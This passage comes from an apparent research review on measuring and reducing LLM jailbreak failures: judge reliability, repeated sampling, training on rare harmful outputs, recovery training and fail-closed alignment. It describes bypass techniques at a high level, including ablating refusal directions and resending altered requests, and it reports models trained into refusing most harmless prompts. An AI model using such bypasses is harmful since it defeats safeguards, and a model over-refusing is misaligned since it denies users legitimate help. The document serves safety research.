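All three judges found failures that a single answer per request had not revealed, but the highest count of failed requests was twice the lowest.

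### What each judge looks for

Keyword matching searches an answer for phrases from a list of refusals and counts the answer as a success for the attacker if it finds none. It doesn't compare the answer with the request, so it also counts strings of unconnected words, answers about something else, and refusals in unusual words as successes. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent text among the 100 answers, some of it containing words from the request. One such answer in 100 is enough to count the request as a failure.

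Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls keyword matching a weak proxy for compliance for much the same reason. Researchers used it in early studies because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

The classifier was trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful and harmless one. It gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a safety failure. When a request has many answers, a separate scoring model first picks one for the classifier to label, so a bad pick can hide a real failure.

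The third judge is Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, following the written criteria of StrongREJECT. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

and anything above 0.5 counts. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts, while one rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't. The criteria tell the judge to treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, which should catch most nonsense. But they also tell it to give the higher rating when in doubt.

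The largest disagreement came from another part of the study, which compared eight jailbreak methods on three models. For one method, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%) and the Qwen3 judge counted four (2.7%). This method ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 merely restated the request. Keyword matching counts a restated request as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't answer the request.

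Neither the classifier nor the Qwen3 judge is consistently stricter. For a different method, the classifier counted no successes while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 of 150. Averaged over the eight methods, the classifier gave the lower success rate (20.0% against 26.8%), but it gave the higher one when the team repeated unchanged requests. Only independent human labels could show which judge was right about a particular answer, and the study has no formal set of them.

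### A small error rate over 100 draws

A judge's false alarms add up over repeated draws just as a model's failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of refusals and its mistakes are independent, it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 100 refusals. A model that always refused would therefore get an attack success rate of about 39%. An error rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the entire 50%.

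Keyword matching would need a higher error rate to reach 100%, but not an implausible one. If a little over 4% of refusals contained no phrase on the list, it would have an even chance of counting all 50 requests as failures. In the 2024 tests by Qi and colleagues, about 4% of the same model's responses to harmful requests began with neither of its two stock phrases. Keyword lists have more than two phrases, so the similarity between these figures is only suggestive.

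A judge's mistakes tend to cluster on certain requests, as real failures do, so fewer requests would have a false alarm than this calculation predicts. The calculation may also not fit the Qwen3 result. The paper says the Qwen3 judge scored every answer and kept the highest score, but for the repeated requests it says the scoring model chose the best candidate. If the Qwen3 judge scored only that answer, it had one chance per request to raise a false alarm instead of 100, though that answer was picked for looking harmful. It could also have missed real failures among the other 99.

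Published error rates for judges are well above 0.5%, though they were measured on harder material. Mu compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. A StrongREJECT judge agreed with them on 89.5% of answers in one and 93.0% in the other, the second-best result of the six. The second dataset contains no refusals, only answers that might or might not count as successful jailbreaks. Mu's scores imply that the StrongREJECT judge wrongly flagged about 15 of the 257 unsuccessful jailbreaks as successful, or 5.8%. At that rate, almost every request would get at least one false alarm in 100 draws. Plain refusals should be much easier to recognize, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how often their judge gets them wrong.

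False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 90 harmful answers and about 500 safe ones. Only 15% of its flags are right, even though it makes few mistakes overall.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) compares two judges on the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model, including answers to altered versions of the requests. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers and the other, *HarmBench*'s classifier, flagged 0.3%. Only 0.12% were flagged by both. On the 20 requests that the model resisted best, almost all of the first judge's flags were false, and these false flags covered about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a request sampled 100 times has a 76% chance of at least one false flag, so the requests on which the model is safest can easily look like failures.

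### Broken text or recovered answers

A sceptic can therefore argue that repeated sampling partly measures the judge's errors. Sampling produces some broken text, many draws give the judge many chances to count that text as a failure, and the study reports the worst result for each request. The counted failures may then be fragments with the right vocabulary rather than useful answers that safety training had suppressed. For keyword matching, this could account for half of the 100%. The problem could well be worse at higher temperatures, since the study's settings were mild.

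However, half of the requests still failed under a judge that requires a specific and convincing answer, up from none when the model answered each request only once. The author's own reading found 21 failures (42%) to the judge's 25, and agreed closely with the judge on the cases the judge had counted. If the reading is right, false alarms can't explain most of the 50%. But the author used no criteria beyond personal judgment, and 50 requests to one 2023 model are a small test.

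Nguyen and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the extra failures are harmful answers that training made unlikely but didn't remove, or a by-product of sampling, such as incoherent text that the judge counts as a failure. They suspect, based on the 50% and 42% figures, that the first explanation accounts for some of the failures, but they call this a hypothesis.

A larger human check supports part of each side. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had two people label 400 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers judged 59% of the flagged answers from greedy decoding to be harmful. The figure was 54% in cases where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled answers, which is where a false alarm would matter most.

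Many flags are false, but the lone flags were only five points less reliable than the greedy ones. The gap should have been much larger if repeated sampling worked mainly by fooling the judge. These answers came from jailbreak attempts, so the percentages may not hold for plain requests. Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT judge for their 10,000-sample counts, but with a higher cut-off.

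Beyer and colleagues used these percentages to correct their attack success rates. With 50 samples per request, no rate fell by more than three percentage points, because most successful runs had several flagged answers. The correction treats the judge's mistakes as independent. If each of three flagged answers has a 54% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is then 90%. But if the judge is either right about all three or wrong about all three, the chance is still 54%. The corrected rates are therefore probably too high, although the check ignored harmful answers that the judge missed, which would raise them.

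Temperature is another way to test the objection. If a judge mistook broken text for harm, its scores should keep rising as the text became less coherent. Beyer and colleagues took 1,000 samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures up to 2.0, with no jailbreak. The highest harm scores came near a temperature of 1, and above that the text quickly became incoherent. Incoherence seems to make this judge miss real failures more often than count false ones. Keyword matching would have counted the incoherent answers as failures to refuse.

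Howard and colleagues found low harm rates at T = 2.0 on prompts answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, which suggests that their judges seldom mislabeled harmless high-temperature text as harmful. But a judge may be more likely to label garbled text harmful when the request is about a weapon.

Some of the effect also appears at temperatures where text is usually coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in fine-tuned models. Models based on Llama always had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, while those based on Mistral showed no discernible difference. Broken text is unlikely to explain the increase in the Llama models.

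### Convincing but wrong

A readable answer can still be wrong, and StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are without checking whether they are true. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information that looked harmful. A StrongREJECT judge accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and four other judging methods accepted between 57% and 82%. The team's own method, which splits an answer into steps and checks each one by web search, accepted 42%. Nobody confirmed that every answer was false, so a few of these acceptances may have been correct.

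In another test, Wu and colleagues reordered the steps of ordinary how-to instructions so that they couldn't work. The StrongREJECT judge had accepted 136 of the originals, and it changed its verdict on only two of them after the reordering. A judge that rejects gibberish may therefore still accept fluent instructions that wouldn't work.

The team then rechecked multi-step answers that four public datasets had labelled successful jailbreaks. Their method rejected 22%, 35% and 51% of the answers in three datasets and none in the fourth. The samples were small, with 49 to 77 answers each, and a rejection means only that an automatic check contradicted the original label. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) instead compares each answer with a reference answer, so that accuracy counts as well as harmfulness.

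It is easier to measure accuracy when the right answer is known. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions, such as school mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (A − B) / A

where A is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and B is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Some methods cost almost no accuracy, while others cost up to 92% on mathematics, and the ones that substantially rewrote the request did especially badly.

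Repeating a request doesn't change its wording, so at ordinary temperatures the answers that aren't refusals may be about as accurate as the model can make them. But high temperatures can ruin accuracy even when the text stays readable, as the min-p mathematics scores showed. Nikolić and colleagues didn't vary the temperature, and Wu and colleagues used existing answers, so neither study measured the accuracy of harmful answers sampled at high temperatures.

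How much accuracy matters depends on the request. A wrong answer about how to pick a lock is of little use to a burglar. But Wu and colleagues argue that a model should refuse to engage at all with some requests, such as those for chemical weapon synthesis routes or threats against identifiable people, so any other response is a failure even if it contains mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues add that harassing text may itself be the harm. A stricter test of accuracy would undercount failures on these requests.

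## The argument for training on unlikely outputs

Some of the failures that repeated sampling finds may be real answers that safety training made rare but didn't remove. If so, an obvious remedy is to train the model on those answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate them) scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Only responses that the model produces get a score. Once the model opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never corrects one directly. Those uncorrected openings can then turn up when someone samples at a higher temperature or samples many times.

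Qi and colleagues made each of these points in 2024. Their proposed fix was to train on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In a footnote, they linked this to exploration, the reinforcement learning problem of getting a learner to try enough different actions, and left the link to future work. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, built a training method on the same reasoning. They point out that an output the model never samples can still become less likely in two indirect ways. Probabilities add up to one, so making refusals more likely makes everything else less likely, and lowering the probability of one bad output may also lower that of similar ones. The strength of the argument depends on how much these indirect effects reduce the probability of bad outputs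 that are never sampled.

### Two responses and one score gap

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a harmful request, a refusal with a reward of 1 and a harmful answer with a reward of 0. Let p be the probability of the harmful answer and g the gap between the two scores. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the score of each response a at a rate of

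π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

where π(a) is its probability and r(a) its reward. This is the form that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for a single decision. The average reward here is 1 − p, so the harmful answer's score falls at a rate of p(1 − p), the refusal's score rises at the same rate, and the gap widens at 2p(1 − p). Each unit of extra gap lowers p by p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

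dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)² ≈ −2p²

where t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. After long training, p is about 1/(2t), so making the failure ten times rarer takes ten times as much training.

One factor of p appears because the harmful answer affects training less as it gets rarer. The other comes from the softmax, since the same change in a score moves a small probability by less. Mei and colleagues proved that, with any number of responses, the shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/t after t training steps, and that this method can't beat that rate by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses the exact gradient, so the slowdown occurs even without bad luck in sampling.

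Now suppose that someone supplies the harmful answer at every step, and training pushes its log-probability down directly. The gap then widens at 2(1 − p), which barely changes as p shrinks, and

dp/dt = −2p(1 − p)² ≈ −2p

so p falls exponentially. Starting from a failure rate of 1%, the two kinds of training take this long:

| Failure rate reached | Training on the model's own samples | Harmful answer supplied |
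|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 3.5 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 4.6 |

The units are arbitrary, and a real model is far more complicated, but the difference in shape is what the argument relies on.

The small samples used in real training make the problem worse. Some methods draw a few responses per request and compare each one's reward with the average of the others. If the model fails to refuse 0.1% of the time, about 99.5% of groups of five responses contain only refusals. If all refusals get the same reward, these groups produce no update.

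Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result for language models. For any request, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the rewards. If nearly all the model's responses to a request score the same, training on that request hardly changes the model, whether those scores are good or bad. The limit also applies to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. In the two-response example, the limit shrinks only with the cube root of p while the true gradient shrinks in proportion to p, so training slows more than the theorem guarantees.

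A test with greedy decoding wouldn't reveal any of this, because the model refuses under greedy decoding once p drops below 50%. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a related result for training on human preferences. If the best response is better than the others by a clear margin, the expected loss from greedy decoding falls exponentially with more data, while the probabilities of the other responses can still be converging.

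### Imitation has a slow tail too

Missing exploration can't be the whole explanation, however. Imitation training maximizes the log-probability of the refusal, log(1 − p), and never samples from the model. In the two-response example it gives

dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p) ≈ −2p²

which is the same slow decline. Supplying the harmful answer doesn't help either if the training objective is still log(1 − p). Zhao and colleagues considered an objective of this kind, called unlikelihood, and expected it to work poorly on rare outputs because its push on an output shrinks with the output's probability. They lowered the log-probability directly instead. So the fast decline depends on the objective as well as on the sample.

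Two papers explain shallow alignment without appealing to exploration. Lyu and colleagues argue that the model has little to learn from the later tokens of a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and a training signal that decays along the response. These explanations are compatible with the exploration argument, but they make it less certain that better exploration alone would fix shallow alignment.

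### Sampling hotter during training

The simplest version of the proposal is to raise the temperature while the model produces its training samples. Unlikely openings then come up more often, and training can correct them.

The two-token model with a failure rate of 0.1% at T = 1 has odds of 999 to 1 against failure, which is a score gap g of ln 999, or about 6.9. At temperature T the odds are e^(g/T), so keeping the failure rate at 0.1% at T = 2 requires doubling the gap to about 13.8. At T = 1, the doubled gap gives odds of 999² to 1, or about one failure in a million.

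Training at T = 2 therefore sets a much harder target, but it also provides more to learn from. If training aims to improve the model's behavior at T = 2, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance at T = 1 still comes up about once in a thousand samples. Changing this one setting cuts the training needed to go from 1% to one in a million, as measured at T = 1, from about 500,000 units to about 2,000. That's still far more than the 4.6 units needed when harmful answers are supplied.

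Training could meet this target by doubling every score gap, but that wouldn't make the model any safer in a useful sense. The model would behave at T = 2 as it used to at T = 1, and at T = 1 as it used to at T = 0.5, which an operator could achieve by halving the temperature. Answers to harmless requests would also lose variety, and anyone who set T = 4 would get the behavior the model used to have at T = 2. To do better, training has to widen the gap between refusing and complying on harmful requests without widening the gaps everywhere else.

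Nonsense is a more immediate problem. In the earlier example with a complying token at 2%, most untruncated samples at T = 2 start with nonsense, and the complying token comes up slightly less often than at T = 1. Training on these samples would mostly teach the model not to produce nonsense. Applying top-p at 0.9 after the temperature would still keep most of the nonsense tokens.

Min-p at 0.1 would remove the junk tokens and make the complying token more common in the samples, but it would also limit how far training could lower that token's probability. When sampling at T = 2, it cuts any token whose probability at T = 1 is less than a hundredth of the top token's. Once training had pushed the complying token to just under 1%, only the refusing token would be left to sample, and training would stop. A service that ran the model at T = 1 without truncation would still draw the complying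 token almost 1% of the time.

Hotter sampling can also backfire if the reward is wrong, because sampling more harmful answers then speeds up learning them instead of correcting them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that a model learning from its own outputs can reinforce only what it already produces, so earlier safety training acts as a buffer against learning harmful behavior. In one test environment, two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the environment in harmful ways, while chat models of the same size showed little or none of this. Under the p² law, if a faulty reward model favored the harmful answer, p would take about 450 units to climb from 0.1% to 1%, the same time it takes to fall from 1% to 0.1% with a correct reward.

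### Importance weights restore the old objective

Importance weights, which corrected the failure estimates of Angell and colleagues, can also be used in training, but there they cancel most of the benefit of sampling at a higher temperature.

When the failure rate p is 0.1%, sampling at T = 2 produces the harmful answer 3.1% of the time, about 31 times as often. Each harmful sample is weighted by the model's probability divided by the sampler's, which is 0.1/3.1, or about 1/31. Multiplying the 3.1% sampling rate by this weight gives the original 0.1%, so the expected gradient is unchanged and p still falls like 1/t.

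Sampling at a higher temperature makes the gradient estimates less noisy. A batch of 1,000 ordinary samples has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers, while a batch of 1,000 at T = 2 contains about 31. The standard error of the estimated failure rate falls from about 100% of the true rate to about 18%. This helps if noise was holding training back, but it can't make the exact gradient larger. Anyone testing hotter sampling should report whether they used weights, because weighted and unweighted training have different objectives.

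A harsher penalty instead changes the objective and leaves the samples as they were. Multiplying the penalty for a harmful answer by 100 divides every time in the middle column of the table by 100, but the probability of a harmful answer, p, still declines as 1/t. For p to decline exponentially, the penalty would have to grow as 1/p. Zhao and colleagues derive such a penalty as one form of their objective. At p = 0.001%, the penalty would be 100,000 times its base value. The update would be right on average, but a batch of 1,000 samples would have only a 1% chance of containing a harmful answer to penalize.

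### Supplying a bad opening

A developer can put a bad opening at the start of the response and train the model to refuse from there, rather than waiting for the model to sample one. Qi and colleagues tried this, with some success against failures caused by varying the decoding settings.

Training on refusals after a supplied opening leaves the opening as likely as before and changes what follows it. The shallow model described earlier starts to comply 0.1% of the time and then gives a harmful answer in 80% of those cases, for a total of 0.08%. In the two-response model, reducing that total to 0.001% by making the openings rarer would take about 49,000 units of training on the model's own samples. Training on refusals after a supplied opening would reach the same total in about 50 units by reducing the 80% to 1%, because harmful answers are common after the opening.

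The calculation assumes that the supplied opening matches the one the model would sample. A harmful answer can start in very many ways, and a developer can supply only some of them, so the result depends on whether the model generalizes to the rest.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation also predicts that this version would help. A refusal is unlikely after a harmful opening, so training on one strongly raises the probability of its tokens. An improvement therefore wouldn't show that missing exploration was the original problem.

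### A second model that finds bad outputs

A third option is to train another model to produce the failures. Zhao and colleagues train it alongside the main model, so that it keeps finding bad outputs as the main model changes. The main model's update has two parts,

ordinary reinforcement learning + α × (push down the log-probability of bad outputs)

where α sets the strength of the second part. The method uses importance weights, but to make the samples represent a target distribution that favors bad outputs, especially those the main model is still relatively likely to give. Earlier work on rare events in reinforcement learning also used special samplers, but only to estimate the standard objective with less variance. Zhao and colleagues change both the objective and the samples, which is how the two-response model gets its exponential decline.

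In small experiments, they report fewer bad outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning for a given average return. But the approach needs a model trained to be harmful, which they acknowledge someone could steal or misuse. They also expect it to be harder to apply to well-trained models, where rare failures matter most, because a model that rarely fails gives the harmful model little to learn from.

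Pushing further on bad outputs can make the average response worse. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting away from the version it started from, partly to keep its text fluent. With this penalty, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reward and 1/β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, refusing scores two points higher, and 1/β is 0.2. The best model for this objective still complies about 0.04% of the time, however long training lasts. Any method that goes below that has to give up some of the combined score, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. This may well be worth it for dangerous requests, but it means that some of the remaining failures come from the objective and would survive even perfect exploration.

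An entropy bonus, commonly used to encourage exploration by rewarding varied output, also keeps the harmful answer's probability above zero. Mei and colleagues proved that training with the bonus converges exponentially fast, but to probabilities more evenly spread than those that maximize reward alone. In the two-response model with a bonus weight of 0.1, the probability of the harmful answer settles at about one in 22,000.

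### Shared parameters

The two-response model gives each response its own score, but a language model computes every response's score from the same parameters. Lowering the score of one harmful answer can therefore lower the scores of thousands of others that the model never sampled. This is probably the best reason to think that training may correct failures that were never sampled.

What a model learns from one wording has to carry over to others to some extent, or training would hardly work. If there were a thousand equally likely wordings of the refusal and a thousand of the harmful answer, each with its own score, all the times in the table would be a thousand times longer. Real models learn to refuse quickly because of this carry-over.

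But sharing parameters doesn't guarantee that the effect goes in the right direction. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on pairs of responses to widen the margin between the preferred and the rejected one. Suppose the probability of the preferred response rises from 10% to 20%, and that of a rejected, unsafe response rises from 1% to 1.5%. The ratio between them grows from 10 to about 13, so the training objective improves even though the unsafe response is now 50% more likely. The paper showed that this can happen when the two responses' gradients overlap strongly, and called it gradient entanglement.

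Theory doesn't settle whether sharing makes the tail fall faster. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, in a simple case where scores depend on shared features, the average shortfall in reward after T steps is at most about ln(T)/T, which is what a 1/t decline would give when averaged over training. This is an upper limit, so the true decline could be faster, and a language model is much more complicated than a linear one.

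### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model on its own outputs sampled at several temperatures and then tested how reliably it refused, though some experiments come close.

Razin and colleagues tried to overcome vanishing gradients by raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus, and found all three inadequate. A short phase of supervised training worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it got after supervised training on all of them. This fits the idea that supplying examples works better than changing the sampler. But they studied the opposite problem, in which good outputs were rare, and used the older models GPT-2 and T5 on ordinary text tasks.

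*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* comes close in another way, by fine-tuning models on their own answers to harmless questions. This left them much less harmful than fine-tuning on human-written answers did. With one set of questions, safety improved after the first pass through the data but ended slightly worse than at the start. The study varied the temperature when testing the models but didn't compare training sets sampled at different temperatures.

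In adversarial training, developers look for requests that break a model and then train on the results. According to Zhao and colleagues, they sometimes change the temperature when sampling responses. Because the requests are also chosen to cause failures, any improvement can't be credited to the temperature.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model at T = 1, 1.5 and 2, with the same number of samples and the same truncation rule, and count coherent harmful answers from each copy at several temperatures. The test would also need a control for sharpening, since a copy trained at T = 2 might refuse more often only because all its score gaps had grown. The control would be the T = 1 copy sampled at a lower temperature, chosen so that its answers to harmless requests were as varied as those of the T = 2 copy.

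## Training a model to recover from a bad beginning

In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after a bad beginning by including such beginnings in its training examples. This worked well in their tests of one model. When other researchers repeated the training on five models, it lowered the failure rate in all five, but three then refused most harmless requests that looked dangerous.

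### Safety recovery examples

Each training example combines a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The response might start with "Step 1:" and a few words of instructions, then switch to "I cannot fulfill your request." Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples.

The team collected 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the later tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy of it without its safeguards wrote the harmful answers. Each training example placed the first k tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random whole number from 1 to 100.

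Training only on refusals could make the model refuse everything, so the team added harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, paired with the original model's own answers. Training minimized

0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log P(original answer | harmless instruction)

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so this objective never rewards the model for producing them.

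The training took only 160 updates, with 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each batch. The team went through the 256 safety requests ten times, and only about 1,280 of the resulting 2,560 safety examples had a harmful opening.

Afterwards, the divergence from the base model was much higher on the later tokens of harmful answers, where safety training had previously changed little.

### The test under varied decoding settings

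The team tested the model at 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0, 20 values of top-p over the same range, and nine values of top-k from 1 to 500. They drew one answer to each request at each decoding setting, which makes 49 answers per request if they changed one setting at a time. They then used a scorer to pick the most unsafe answer, and counted the request as a failure if that answer was harmful.

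They used harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct and from HEx-PHI, the set of 330 in their earlier experiments. They also supplied harmful openings directly, and tried an attack that adds text to the request, optimized to make the model start complying.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Varied decoding, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
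| 5 harmful tokens supplied, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized text, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

By the team's measure, the model's usefulness hardly changed. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The decoding tests supplied no opening, so any bad beginning came from sampling. The openings written in for training must have resembled the sampled ones closely enough for the training to carry over. This is good evidence that training on states a model would rarely reach on its own can make its refusals more robust to sampling. It provides little evidence about raising the temperature during training, because the team didn't use sampling to find the openings.

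Half the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so extra practice at refusing from the start could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. When the team started the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens, the model could no longer refuse from the start, but training still reduced its failure rate from 57.0% to 4.5%.

None of the temperatures was above 1, so the decoding result applies to ordinary temperatures and repeated draws. The training could work less well at the higher temperatures that Howard and colleagues used.

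### The failures that remained

Training made these failures rarer but did not eliminate them. The remaining 11.3% is about 37 of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. If every request had the same chance of failing on each of 49 draws, that chance would have fallen from about 1.6% to 0.24%. At 0.24%, a thousand draws would produce at least one harmful answer for about nine requests in ten. The true share would be lower because real failures tend to cluster on certain requests.

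Some failures may come from beginnings unlike those in the training set, which were all taken from one model's answers to 256 requests. After the same training, the failure rate was about eleven times higher on the HEx-PHI test set than on MaliciousInstruct.

Recovery examples always put the harmful text before the refusal, so they don't train the model to handle a refusal that turns harmful halfway through. Lyu and colleagues produced this failure by inserting harmful text.

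*A2D* (2025) trains a different type of model, a diffusion language model, to refuse harmful content at any position. Such a model starts with hidden tokens and can fill them in any order, so it has no fixed opening to protect. The method hides a random selection of tokens in a harmful answer and trains the model to fill the gaps with the end-of-text token. In safe answers, the model learns to restore the original words. The amount of hidden text varies, so the model trains on responses that range from nearly empty to nearly complete.

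The original experiment covered only Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Qi and colleagues couldn't repeat its safety training because Meta hadn't published the data, so they trained the finished model further on their own examples. They call this approach inherently sub-optimal, and the same examples might have a larger effect if they were included in the original training.

They also acknowledge that future attacks may adapt to the defence. The optimized text was their closest test of an adaptive attack, because they optimized it against each model they tested. But it was designed to make the model start complying, which is the situation the model was trained for. It still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, and an attack designed with the recovery training in mind might do better.

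### Five models and their needless refusals

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the recovery training on five models to compare it with their own method. They attacked each model with six kinds of jailbreak, based on 200 harmful requests (100 for the slowest attack on Qwen2.5-14B). They also gave each model 50 prompts from XSTest that look dangerous but are harmless.

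| Model | Jailbreak success, original | Jailbreak success, recovery training | XSTest answered, original | XSTest answered, recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 98% | 26% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 94% | 98% |

Llama3-8B went from answering 49 of the 50 harmless prompts to 13, a much larger decline than the two-point drop on AlpacaEval suggested. The two results are compatible because ordinary instructions seldom look dangerous. After recovery training, all five models still answered 96% to 97% of ordinary Alpaca prompts. The harmless half of the training mix also came from Alpaca, so it probably taught the models very little about borderline requests.

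Conversation quality also fell in four of the five models. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of 10, Llama3-8B fell from 6.4 to 3.8 and Qwen2.5-14B from 7.0 to 4.8.

The training hardly protected Gemma2-9B. One jailbreak succeeded 82% of the time both before and after training. Coalson and Hong found that this jailbreak almost completely suppressed a signal inside the network that normally leads to refusal. When they restored the signal while the model was answering, the jailbreak stopped working entirely. Recovery training had apparently left the model dependent on this one signal to refuse.

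### More than one way to refuse

Coalson and Hong designed their own method, fail-closed alignment, to remove that dependence. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones gives a direction that tends to be active when the model refuses. Removing only this direction from the internal states of four models made them comply with many harmful requests. The six kinds of jailbreak also weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

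A system that complies when one part fails is "fail-open", in the engineering term the method's name plays on. Training repeats three steps, ten times over:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction found earlier, whenever the model processes a harmful training example.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

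If h is an internal state, removing the directions leaves

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all those found so far. If the state is (3, 4, 5) and the directions lie along the first two axes, what is left is (0, 0, 5). The model has to find a way to refuse that uses only what is left. Once training is over, nothing is removed, and the model can use all the ways of refusing that it has learned.

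On Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training instead removed only the newest direction, the share rose to 97%. So training had to remove all the earlier directions at once to stop the model from relying on them.

This training puts the model into unlikely internal states instead of having it continue from an unlikely, bad opening. Both methods aim to make the model refuse even when the process that usually leads to refusal fails.

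Coalson and Hong compared it with recovery training and three other methods:

- **CAT** (continuous adversarial training) alters the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens until the model tends to comply, then trains it to refuse.
- **LAT** (latent adversarial training) does something similar to the internal states deeper in the network.
- **DeepRefusal** removes a single refusal direction at random layers and token positions, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains on harmful openings.

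CAT and LAT search for a harmful alteration at each update, which takes about eleven forward and eleven backward passes through the network. Fail-closed alignment takes about two of each, and the other methods take about one.

### Up to 7,200 altered requests

The team also tested two of the models against an attack that resends a request with random changes, such as shuffled letters and different capitalization, until the model gives a harmful answer or the attack reaches 7,200 attempts. In the next table, the jailbreak and XSTest figures are averages over all five models.

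| Training | Jailbreak success | XSTest answered | Llama2-7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma2-2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 59% | 58% | 12% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46% | 22% | 48% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61% | 20% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 60% | 24% | 8% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 80% | 14% | 12% |

Fail-closed alignment cut the failure rate from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. DeepRefusal and LAT did slightly better on Gemma2-2B, but such small gaps are weak evidence that they work better. Every figure at 7,200 attempts is a multiple of 2%, which suggests the test used 50 requests, so 8% and 12% would differ by only two requests.

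DeepRefusal's lead on Gemma2-2B might not last with more attempts either. Its failure rate rose from 1.3% after 1,200 attempts to 4.4% after 3,600 and 8.0% after 7,200. The rate for fail-closed alignment rose only from 11.1% after 3,600 attempts to 12.0% after 7,200.

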